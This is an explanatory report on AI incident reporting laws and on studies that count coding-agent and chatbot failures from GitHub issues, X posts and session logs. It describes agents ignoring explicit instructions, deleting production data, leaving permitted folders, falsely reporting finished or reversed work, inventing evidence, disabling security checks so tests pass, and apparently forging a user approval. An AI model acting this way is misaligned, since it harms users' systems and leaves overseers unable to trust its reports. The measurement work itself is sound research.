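California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is the only one of these laws written specifically for companion chatbots. It covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI clearly fits this definition, and ChatGPT arguably does too, since the law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help.

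Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The reports will include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the operator's procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They will not include how many users died or came to harm, or how many times the chatbot gave a dangerous answer.

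A count of referrals is hard to interpret because it rises not only when more users are in distress, but also when the product gains users, the company gets better at detecting distress, or its software raises more false alarms. A company that misses half of its users in danger could report half as many referrals as a more careful rival and look safer. Under SB 243, OpenAI's total could have included the more than 100 referrals it cites in Adam Raine's case, but it would not have included his death.

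SB 243 doesn't require companies to report how many users they have or to estimate how many of those users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. With those figures and the count of referrals, researchers could work out what share of the people at risk received a referral.

### A deleted database and a suicide

If a coding agent permanently deleted a small company's live database, none of the three state laws on frontier models would require a report, because nobody would be injured and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The threshold applies to each incident separately, so 20,000 deletions costing $100,000 each would do $2 billion of damage without requiring a report. The rule on deceptive models covers only deception of the developer, so it wouldn't apply to a case like Replit's, where the agent misled its user about whether a rollback would work.

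Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would not normally apply when a coding agent deletes data, even after 2027, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system. Article 55 might apply if the loss counted as "serious harm to property", but the Act sets no minimum sum. A deletion like the one at PocketOS, where the host restored the data within days, would probably not count. SB 243 does not cover lost data.

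Lowering the American threshold would not be enough to get such cases reported, because the company required to report may not know about the accident. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had trained the model, but the people who first dealt with the deletion worked at PocketOS and the hosting company, Railway, neither of which trains frontier models. Anthropic may have learned of the case from the news.

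If a teenager died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, the state laws would require a report only if the case involved "loss of control" of the model, because one death is too few to count as a catastrophic risk. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", so a lawyer might argue that a chatbot acting against its safety training is out of its developer's control. But the California Legislature mentions the term alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, which suggests it refers to a model that escapes or resists its developer rather than one that gives a harmful reply.

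A company would therefore probably conclude that it had nothing to report. In a case like Adam Raine's, outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-4o counts as a frontier model, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train the model.

In the EU, Article 73 would not normally cover the death either, since a general chatbot is not high-risk. Article 55 could cover it if the model is powerful enough and the chatbot "directly or indirectly" led to the death. Of these duties, only Article 55 is likely to require a report of an individual suicide. But the company is the first to judge whether the chatbot led to the death, and it may be denying this in court while it decides. Under SB 243, the company would count any crisis referrals the teenager received, but it would not have to report the death.

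So none of these laws clearly requires a company to report the deletion, and only Article 55 is likely to require a report of the suicide.

### No totals before 2027

None of these laws required any authority to publish totals by December 2026. California's first summary is due from January 2027, and the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, listed no totals as of May 2026. All three states exempt individual reports from their public-records laws, so the public can't request them. In the EU, Article 73 requires national authorities to forward reports to the Commission, but not to publish them.

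The state summaries will contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information, and the reporting threshold is so high that the first summary could easily be empty. An empty summary could mean that no critical safety incidents happened, that companies failed to notice them, or that companies chose not to report them. Agents could still be deleting databases, since those incidents may not meet the threshold.

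Adding the three states' totals could count the same incident three times, since the largest models are used in all three. Anonymised summaries may not contain enough detail to remove the duplicates. California's total may also be too low, because the state can let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule that need not require a report to California. New York's law has the same option but requires the developer to send the state a copy.

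California's threshold is also unlikely to fall soon, because SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not of "critical safety incident."

### The case for and against mandatory reports

Aviation and medicine have for decades had reporting systems that suit everyday failures better. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, even if they doubt that the drug was responsible. An equivalent rule for chatbots would cover a heavy user's suicide without requiring the company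 to concede that its product had contributed. Neither system produces rates by itself, because many events go unreported. The government also collects figures on flights and flying hours, which can be used to calculate accident rates, but no equivalent official figure exists for AI sessions.

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have the evidence and often keep it to themselves. The California Legislature found that voluntary disclosures were not "consistent and sufficient", and Allmendinger and colleagues found that investors rarely hear of specific incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to know about critical incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) adds that reports can reveal risks early and hold providers accountable.

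One argument against reporting requirements is that they burden companies. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and California chose not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. Detailed reports could also reveal weaknesses that others might exploit or, with chatbots, expose users' private conversations. If the threshold for reporting is low, authorities might receive too many trivial reports, since coding agents often make small mistakes.

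Requiring companies to report the incidents they discover can also discourage them from looking. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its agents closely will have more failures to report than one that reads few of its logs, and may look more dangerous as a result.

The objections about cost and secrecy apply mainly to detailed reports on single events. They are weaker against requiring companies to publish the number of sessions each year and totals for a few well-defined failures, such as deletions that the user had not authorised and could not undo. These totals need not reveal any user's conversations, and they would come much closer to a failure rate than anything these laws require. Companies could still report fewer failures by not looking for them, unless the law also specified how to search, for example by having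 outsiders check a random sample of sessions. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest developers, though the auditors will check whether companies comply with the state's safety rules, not how often their products fail.

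## What users' public complaints show

Users of coding agents often complain in public when something goes wrong. They may report the failure on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or post a screenshot on X. Journalists cover few of these failures, so the complaints include many that the incident databases miss. Two studies from 2026 collected and classified these complaints on a large scale.

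### 547 failures on GitHub

Most projects on GitHub have an issue tracker, a public list where users report bugs and request features. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. The first author and two other annotators then read the candidates and kept 547, discarding setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no practical consequences. The study covered harm during ordinary work, so it excluded hackers' attacks on agents.

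After training, the two annotators independently labelled trial sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their labels almost always matched the first author's, so the three evidently applied the definitions in the same way. But they could not check whether the complaints were true, because they usually had only what the user had written. The paper calls the failures "confirmed", meaning that people read the complaints and agreed that they described safety failures.

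The table lists six of the most common types. One issue could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | Issues | Share of the 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation (breaking an explicit instruction) | 221 | 40.4% | Changing a configuration file after the user had forbidden changes to existing code |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Deleting 3,421 lines of working code |
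| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Leaving the permitted folder and editing another project's files |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Relying on week-old notes and trying to replace a system that already worked |
| False claim of work done | 86 | 15.7% | Reporting that it had reversed a change when it had not |
| Fabricated evidence | 53 | 9.7% | Inventing a project history to explain a crash |

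The researchers also graded each failure from 1 to 5. A 1 is a trivial style issue, and a 2 makes the code harder to maintain. A 3 is hidden damage, such as an agent disabling security checks so that a failing test will pass. A 4 is severe damage that people can repair with a lot of work, and a 5 is immediate, irreversible damage. They gave 176 failures a 4 ("high") and 150 a 5 ("critical"), together 326, or 60% of all the failures. In 170 cases, the failure led to data loss.

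In one of the failures graded 5, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a database and related services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Without checking the prices or the size of the data, which was only 35 megabytes, the agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created duplicates of other services. It gave no warning about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

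Nothing crashed in this case, and the agent appeared to have done its job. The case also shows that the grades don't measure the size of the harm. The PocketOS deletion disrupted many businesses for a weekend, but it might get only a 4 on this scale because the hosting company restored the data.

### Which tasks the complaints came from

More than 65% of the failures happened when users asked the agent to fix a bug or to set up or configure something. Requests to write documentation accounted for 46 failures, and requests to make code run faster accounted for 18. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that fixing and configuring require an agent to change files and settings, which gives it more chances to do damage.

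In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to patch a live web application and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. Without checking compatibility, it also added a software library that the hosting platform couldn't run, and the live system crashed. The developer wrote that the repairs took several hours.

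Reported failures may be concentrated in these tasks simply because people use agents for them most often. If developers ask for bug fixes ten times as often as for documentation, they will report more failures in bug fixing even if the two are equally risky. The paper acknowledges this and warns against treating the figures as risks per task. But it also says that letting an agent alter code "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown, which a collection containing only failures cannot establish.

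The difference in severity is somewhat better evidence because it does not depend on how often people start each kind of task. About 65% of bug-fixing failures and 68% of setup failures were rated 4 or 5 for severity, compared with fewer than half of those in documentation and optimisation. This comparison assumes that users are equally willing to report minor failures in every kind of task.

### 698 incidents on X

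The second study comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, discarded about 95% of the posts and left 183,420.

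The images in these 183,420 posts could be of any kind, although the paper's summary calls the posts "transcripts". An LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) then read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The judge was supposed to give 0 to a post without a transcript of what the AI did, and no more than 3 to one where an ordinary error was at least as likely an explanation. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that an ordinary error explained less well, although the evidence could still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful.

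Of the 183,420 posts, 895 scored 5 or more. Many of these described the same events, and 112 were about one agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. After merging the repeats, the researchers had 698 incidents. About three-quarters of them (516) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8.

The researchers tested the judge on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. It agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests the judge is reliable in clear cases, but a test on 52 hand-picked posts cannot detect a rare error. Even rare errors matter here because if the judge wrongly passed one in every 500 posts that should have failed, more than 360 of the 895 would be mistakes.

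### A 4.9-fold rise in five months

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction 1.3-fold. More discussion of the subject on X therefore cannot fully explain the increase.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list other possible explanations, including more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in what people report. Several popular coding models came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model act on a user's computer and accounts. The study did not measure whether incidents grew faster than the use of agents, so the rise may not mean a higher failure rate.

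The same researchers have kept counting incidents in a project called the Loss of Control Observatory. They recorded 158 in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026). Most did no significant harm, according to *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of* (The News International, 2026).

July's figure was nearly double June's, but it was still only about ten incidents a day, the same as in the last month of the original study. If incidents had kept growing at the paper's estimated rate of about 47% a month, July would have had well over 1,500. Instead, the monthly count fell by about half at some point in the spring and then recovered, and swings that large make it a poor guide to the long-term trend.

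### Why 547 out of 16,586 is not a failure rate

Of the 16,586 GitHub issues, 547 (3.3%) described a safety failure. This is not the share of coding sessions that go wrong, because people open issues when something has gone wrong or is missing. The figure therefore leaves out successful sessions, which are presumably the great majority.

The percentage of issues about safety also depends on how many other problems users report. Suppose a tracker contains 1,000 issues, 33 of them about safety failures and 500 about a fault in the installer. If the company had fixed the installer before release, the tracker would have contained 500 issues, and the share about safety would have been 6.6% instead of 3.3%, even though the agent was equally safe in both cases.

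The count of 547 is incomplete, because many users who lose a file will restore it and carry on without reporting the loss. The language models that filtered the issues may also have missed some failures, since the researchers preferred a smaller set of clear cases to a larger set with more mistakes. Because both numbers in the fraction are wrong for estimating the failure rate per session, 3.3% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on that rate.

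The same objection applies to dividing 698 by 183,420. Shaffer Shane and colleagues state that calculating a real rate would require the total number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved, which cannot be determined from public posts.

The counts also can't be used to rank products. Much of the GitHub sample concerns Claude Code, and Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to its popularity and busy issue tracker. An equally dangerous agent whose maker takes complaints by private email would not appear in the sample.

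### Screenshots, repeats and who complains

Anyone can fake a screenshot. A link to a shared conversation is better evidence because the AI company hosts the page and the user can't edit it, but many failures of coding agents happen in programs that don't produce such links. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of fakes by telling their judge, a language model, to mark down jokes, advertising and implausible claims. That should remove crude fakes, but the model has little chance of spotting a careful one from an image.

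They accept that some reports may be false, and compare their method with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulator cannot be sure that every report is true, but a cluster of similar ones can justify an investigation. The comparison is a good defence of using the posts as an early warning, but a weaker defence of the exact total.

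Genuine posts can also mislead, because users on GitHub often leave out the prompts they gave the agent, either for privacy or because they don't think to include them. Outsiders then can't check exactly what the agent was told to do, just as they couldn't check what Lemkin had told Replit's agent.

The Replit deletion also shows how hard it is to count events from posts. It happened in July 2025, three months before the X study began, but people were still posting about it in October and December. The researchers' list of 698 incidents includes a post from each of those months as a separate incident. Their software had grouped the two with three other posts about Replit, but a manual check separated all five. A few repeats make little difference to the total, but they show that the study dates an incident by its post, which may be months after the event.

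The people who complain publicly are not typical users. X attracts technology workers and AI enthusiasts, and employees may not be free to post about what happened on a company's systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and they are very likely right.

Selection also makes failures look more serious than they usually are. A user who has lost weeks of work has much more reason to write a long complaint than one whose agent renamed a variable. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent visible, severe failures, so the share of all failures that are high or critical in severity is probably much lower than the 60% they report.

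Neither study reveals much about the harm alleged in the chatbot lawsuits. The GitHub issues are about programming, and the judge in the X study had instructions to exclude or heavily mark down posts by users who seemed paranoid or were role-playing with a chatbot about its consciousness. That rule makes sense for a study of misbehaving agents, but it removes many of the people most likely to have delusions. The lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death does appear in the X data, after Reuters reported it.

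### Disputes over "deception" and "scheming"

Al Hasan and Biswas define "deception" as a statement that the agent has done something, without evidence that it did. They apply the term to the output, not the model's intent. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running the tests gets the label whether it was hiding a failure or just producing the sentence that usually ends a programming task.

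The paper sometimes departs from this neutral meaning. It describes agents that "feign" completing a task and "mask" their inability to do it, and both words imply a motive. Some of the evidence for motive comes from the agents' own apologies. One agent that had made up a project history later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." This apology is unreliable for the same reasons as the PocketOS agent's confession.

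The term "scheming" is also confusing, because the X study uses it more broadly than safety researchers do. They use it for an AI that pursues a goal its developer or user does not share and conceals that it is doing so. The study counts an incident as "scheming-related" if it involves either misalignment or concealment, and a single action against the user's wishes can count as misalignment. An agent that openly deletes files against instructions therefore qualifies. The judge rated misalignment and concealment separately for every post, but the paper doesn't report how many incidents involved both.

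The paper's examples show how broad the category is. They include the loss of Grigorev's course records, which happened after he read the agent's proposal and let it go ahead, and the disputed outage at Amazon. Even in the incident with the highest score, the agent acted publicly, though it was manipulative and nobody had asked it to act. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library, had rejected the agent's proposed code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him for it.

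The word "related" tends to disappear when others repeat the finding. Common Dreams, a news site, reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming".

Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer part of this criticism in the paper. They told the judge to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and they write that the more serious harms, such as the deleted databases, may have happened because the AI misunderstood instructions, not because it had a hidden goal. They defend the broad category by arguing that disobedience and lying could be early signs of something worse, as near misses in aviation can give warning of a crash. That is a reasonable basis for a monitoring project, but a plainer name, such as "unauthorised or misleading actions", would have described most of the examples better.

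Some cases look like deliberate deceit. In one, Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, as if the user had sent it. It then released the site, deleting files in the process, and afterwards insisted that the message had come from the user. Readers can't tell from the screenshot whether Claude forged the message or simply continued past the end of its own reply, wrote the user's next message and then treated it as real. The damage to the site would be the same in both cases.

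METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* distinguishes disobedience from concealment more clearly by scoring them separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It rated how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and what steps it took to conceal this. In 25 incidents, the agent did both to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. These are selected cases, so the proportions don't apply to agents in general.

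### What complaints add to news reports

The OECD monitor reduced hundreds of separate failures to two news events. It recorded the X study as one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and the observatory's July figures as another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified from the same months.

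Most of the missing cases are ordinary. Six of the posts on X about Claude deleting data each describe a different accident. In one, a script removed about ten times as many bookmarks as the user intended. In another, the agent emptied a Downloads folder by following links without checking where they led. The others involved an app's source folder, a small database, some user accounts and a set of recorded calls. Newspapers have little reason to cover these, but a developer is much more likely to have this kind of accident than one like PocketOS's.

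Users also complain about failures that destroy nothing, such as false claims that work is finished. These rarely make the news, but they account for about one in six of the GitHub failures. They are a particular problem for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its summaries, because the false claims appear in those summaries.

Al Hasan and Biswas compared the 547 complaints with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. None of the papers covered destructive operations or authorization bypasses, and two covered constraint violations. Ten dealt with copyright violations, which came up in only one complaint. The researchers take this as a sign that academics have concentrated on the risks of older tools, which could suggest code but not run it.

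They are probably right about the destructive operations. The copyright figures are harder to interpret, because a user notices at once when a folder disappears but may never learn that an agent has copied somebody else's code. The developer with the Azure database took six months to notice a failure that cost money every month. Finding the failures that users never discover requires reading complete sessions, including the ones that seemed to go well.

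## What logs of coding sessions show

Someone who posts a complaint describes only the session that went wrong. Some coding tools record every session, including those that went well, so researchers can use the logs to calculate how often failures occur. The logs also contain the user's prompts, which complaints often leave out, so researchers can check what the agent had permission to do.

Judging harm from logs requires the users' prompts as well as the agents' commands, because a command alone can mislead. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals for their agents, on machines with credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The developers had created both tables shortly before as scratch copies and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions were authorised and harmless. A search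 for destructive commands would have counted them as two failures. But nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

### 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of failures in logs of coding sessions. It covers 20,574 sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,639 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code and its history. Developers had made 14,789 of the sessions public through SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with an agent as files inside the project. The other 5,785 came from an early release of a dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. About 60% of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest in command-line tools such as Claude Code.

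Tang and colleagues looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. This is narrower than "failure" as used so far. If an agent deletes a file and the developer restores it without comment, or never notices, they do not count it.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it checked whether the conversation supported each one and discarded nearly half, leaving 16,118. About 2,000 of the discarded episodes involved something the agent had done unasked, but the developer had shown no sign of minding. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 full sessions and found that the model had missed few episodes.

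There were about eight episodes for every ten sessions, but they clustered. When one session contained an episode, the next session in the same repository contained one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the first session contained none.

The most common type was breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of episodes, close to the 40% among the GitHub complaints. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Another developer asked an agent to check that a feature was finished. The agent said all ten parts were complete, but the feature failed as soon as the developer used it.

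The table gives the outcomes, with some of the counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Episodes | Share | Per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only effort or trust | about 14,590 | 90.50% | about 7,090 |
| Damage, easily reversed | 1,361 | 8.44% | 662 |
| Damage, hard to reverse | 11 | 0.07% | 5 |
| No damage or cost | about 13 | 0.08% | 6 |
| Impossible to tell from the log | about 147 | 0.91% | 71 |

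Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of the GitHub complaints they studied as high or critical in severity, while fewer than 9% of the episodes in these logs did any known damage. The two scales differ, but a gap this large is strong evidence that people mostly complain in public about the worst failures.

Most of the 11 worst episodes involved an agent going beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. In a third case, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the Terraform settings for the app's user accounts, which replaced the whole set of accounts and destroyed user data. Its next change would have deleted the accounts again, but the developer saw this in an error message and told the agent to stop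 and only plan a recovery.

Nine of the 11 affected the whole project or systems outside it, such as that account service. By contrast, about three-quarters of the easily reversed damage was to the code or the current task, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version.

### One session in 1,900

The logs contain 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions, or about one in 1,900. A count this small could differ considerably from the long-run average by chance. Treating the episodes as rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution) gives a 95% interval of 5.5 to 19.7 for that average, or roughly one in 3,700 to one in 1,000 sessions if each episode fell in a separate session. The same 11 episodes come to about one for every 150 repositories.

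The interval accounts only for chance, not for wrong labels or atypical sessions, and there are reasons to suspect both.

When two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand, GPT-5.4 matched their agreed answer on severity only 64% of the time. The researchers had matched each other 71% of the time, so severity is hard for people to judge too. The small sample is a more serious problem. A random 100 episodes would include, on average, only 0.07 that were hard to reverse, so this sample probably contained none. If so, it can't show whether the model was right about the 11 episodes it labelled hard to reverse, or how many others it missed. If just 1% of the episodes labelled "easily reversed" were really hard to reverse, the total would rise from 11 to about 25, and the rate to about one in 800. The 147 episodes with an unknown outcome could add more.

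Tang and colleagues also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, to repeat the whole analysis on 500 sessions. They report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. But 2% of all 16,118 episodes would be 322, or one for every 64 sessions, so this check rules out only rates about 30 or more times as high as the one they found.

The model also rated the damage using only the conversation, which often ends before the outcome is clear. Alexey Grigorev's course database, for example, would have looked permanently lost for the first 24 hours. Some of the 11 developers may also have recovered their data later, and others may have discovered damage only after the session ended.

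The sessions come from people who chose to publish their logs, mostly early adopters working on public projects. The rate at companies could be higher, because public projects may have no live database to destroy, or lower, because companies may have better backups and tighter permissions.

Some of the worst sessions may be missing. Baumann and colleagues warn that their dataset leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, because logs become public only along with saved code. SpecStory keeps its logs in the project folder, so an agent that deleted the folder could also delete the record of the deletion.

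The figure of one in 1,900 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for developers like these using the agents available up to April 2026. It is still much better evidence of how often agents do lasting damage than any count of news reports or complaints.

### Fewer episodes, but more broken instructions among them

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 user turns fell by about 12, on a straight-line estimate. A turn is one message from the user and the agent's work in response.

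Some of the fall in the rate of episodes could come from developers switching tools, although better agents are the obvious explanation. More of the later sessions took place on the command line, where Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns, compared with 13 in editors. They repeated their analysis separately for editors and the command line, but they give those results only for the types of episode, not for the overall rate.

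Among the remaining episodes, the shares with broken constraints and inaccurate progress reports both grew, while the shares with faulty code and misdiagnosed problems shrank. The increase in broken constraints is well supported because it appears both in editors and on the command line. The evidence for an increase in inaccurate reports is weaker because the change within each setting was small enough to be due to chance.

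Agents can break constraints less often even as the share of episodes with broken constraints grows, if the total number of episodes falls enough. For example, if episodes fell from 12 to 6 per 100 turns while the share with broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, episodes with broken constraints would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 turns.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the shift. A company can automatically check whether code passes its tests and reward the model when it does, but it is harder to check whether the agent left a file alone when asked to, or described its work honestly. If they are right, agents will keep improving faster at programming than at following rules, which the agent in the PocketOS deletion failed to do.

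### What half of all turns means

The current version of SWE-chat, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from 707 repositories. Baumann and colleagues report that developers using Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. The combined figure of 50.2% does not show that coding agents fail half the time.

However, pushback includes any correction, and a correction can just supply information the developer had left out. Baumann and colleagues also had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The average score of 73 is probably too high because abandoned sessions are missing. If 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and were counted as zero, the average would fall to 59.

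Developers also interrupt agents for many reasons. In one session, the developer asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory notes), and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. But about 15% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent presented its plan, before it had changed any code. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

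The two studies share some of their data, but their different definitions led to very different counts. For command-line sessions, about two-thirds of them from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues counted 5 episodes per 100 turns, while Baumann and colleagues counted about 46 pushbacks. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately, whereas Tang and colleagues treated several corrections of one problem as a single episode and dropped episodes that the conversation did not clearly support.

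Neither count includes failures that the developer overlooked. To find some of these, Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each change. The scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 added lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, a practice known as vibe coding, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. The two groups may have been building different things, and some of the scanner's warnings are false alarms. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to more than half in recent months, so failures that nobody points out in the chat may become a larger share of all failures.

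### Two company figures

Companies have far larger logs. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's traffic from June 2026. The sample covered 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions, more than 600 times as many sessions as Tang and colleagues had, but the study is about computing load, not failures. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a public dataset of 28.5 million actions, nearly all by Copilot's cloud agent, but the user's instructions are often missing from the session record or hard to extract. Without them, researchers cannot reliably tell whether the user wanted a deletion.

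Two companies have published figures on harmful or suspicious behaviour in their own logs, and both figures are easy to misuse.

Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't requested. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The two percentages count harm graded 7 or above, but the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

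The comparison between the two modes is still uncertain because Anthropic has not said what share of each kind of session the pipeline flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm across all sessions. People may also use the two modes for different work. Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production. If many people already did so in the spring, manual sessions would have had more opportunities to damage production. The company's separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem because it tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands.

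OpenAI's figure covers coding agents that its own staff use. In March 2026 the company reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of runs. That is roughly one alert per 20,000 to 90,000 runs, which looks far better than one in 1,900.

But an alert flags suspicious behaviour, which may not have harmed anyone. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff deliberately testing whether an agent would misbehave, so the count overstates how often this happens in normal work. It also omits whatever the company failed to detect, and OpenAI has not published enough to show which error is larger. Its staff may also write instructions differently from ordinary customers and know the models' weaknesses better or worse than they do. The figure therefore cannot show that OpenAI's agents are safer than those in the public logs.

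### Damage is rare partly because people are watching

Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage they found as proof that agents are safe. They argue that developers catch many problems before they spread, and that this protection will weaken as people give agents longer tasks and check on them less.

Their main evidence is that in 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself in only 2.99%, and the developer took over in the rest. But the study understates how often agents correct themselves, because it counts an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. An agent that deletes the wrong file and restores it before the developer comments would normally not appear in the data.

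Developers tend to give command-line agents broader tasks than agents in editors. When command-line agents did damage, it reached external systems in 7.8% of cases, against 1.6% in editors. The published percentages imply about six hard-to-reverse episodes on the command line (roughly one in 1,400 sessions) and five in editors (roughly one in 2,400). With so few cases, the difference in these rates could easily be chance.

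The argument is still plausible, and the Terraform case supports it. The developer was too late to save the first set of user data but stopped the agent before it deleted the accounts again. Agents also don't often ask for help. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found the reverse on complex tasks in its own, much larger sample, so it is unclear how often agents check with their users.

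Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they supervised an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. They often understood what an agent had done from the results they could inspect, but were less sure about what it did out of view.

People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching can work well when an agent spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction,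 but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones.

The rate of one in 1,900 therefore describes agents working with a developer who is usually close by and reading the results. It may be too low for agents left running overnight, and the public logs contain little evidence about them. In SWE-chat, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes.

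## What data on chatbot users show

Some developers publish their coding sessions, but few people publish their chatbot conversations. Most data on ordinary users therefore come from the companies that hold the conversations, psychiatric records and surveys. These sources cover many people who never sued or spoke to a journalist, but they mostly describe how users feel and seldom show how a chatbot affected them.

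### OpenAI's weekly estimates

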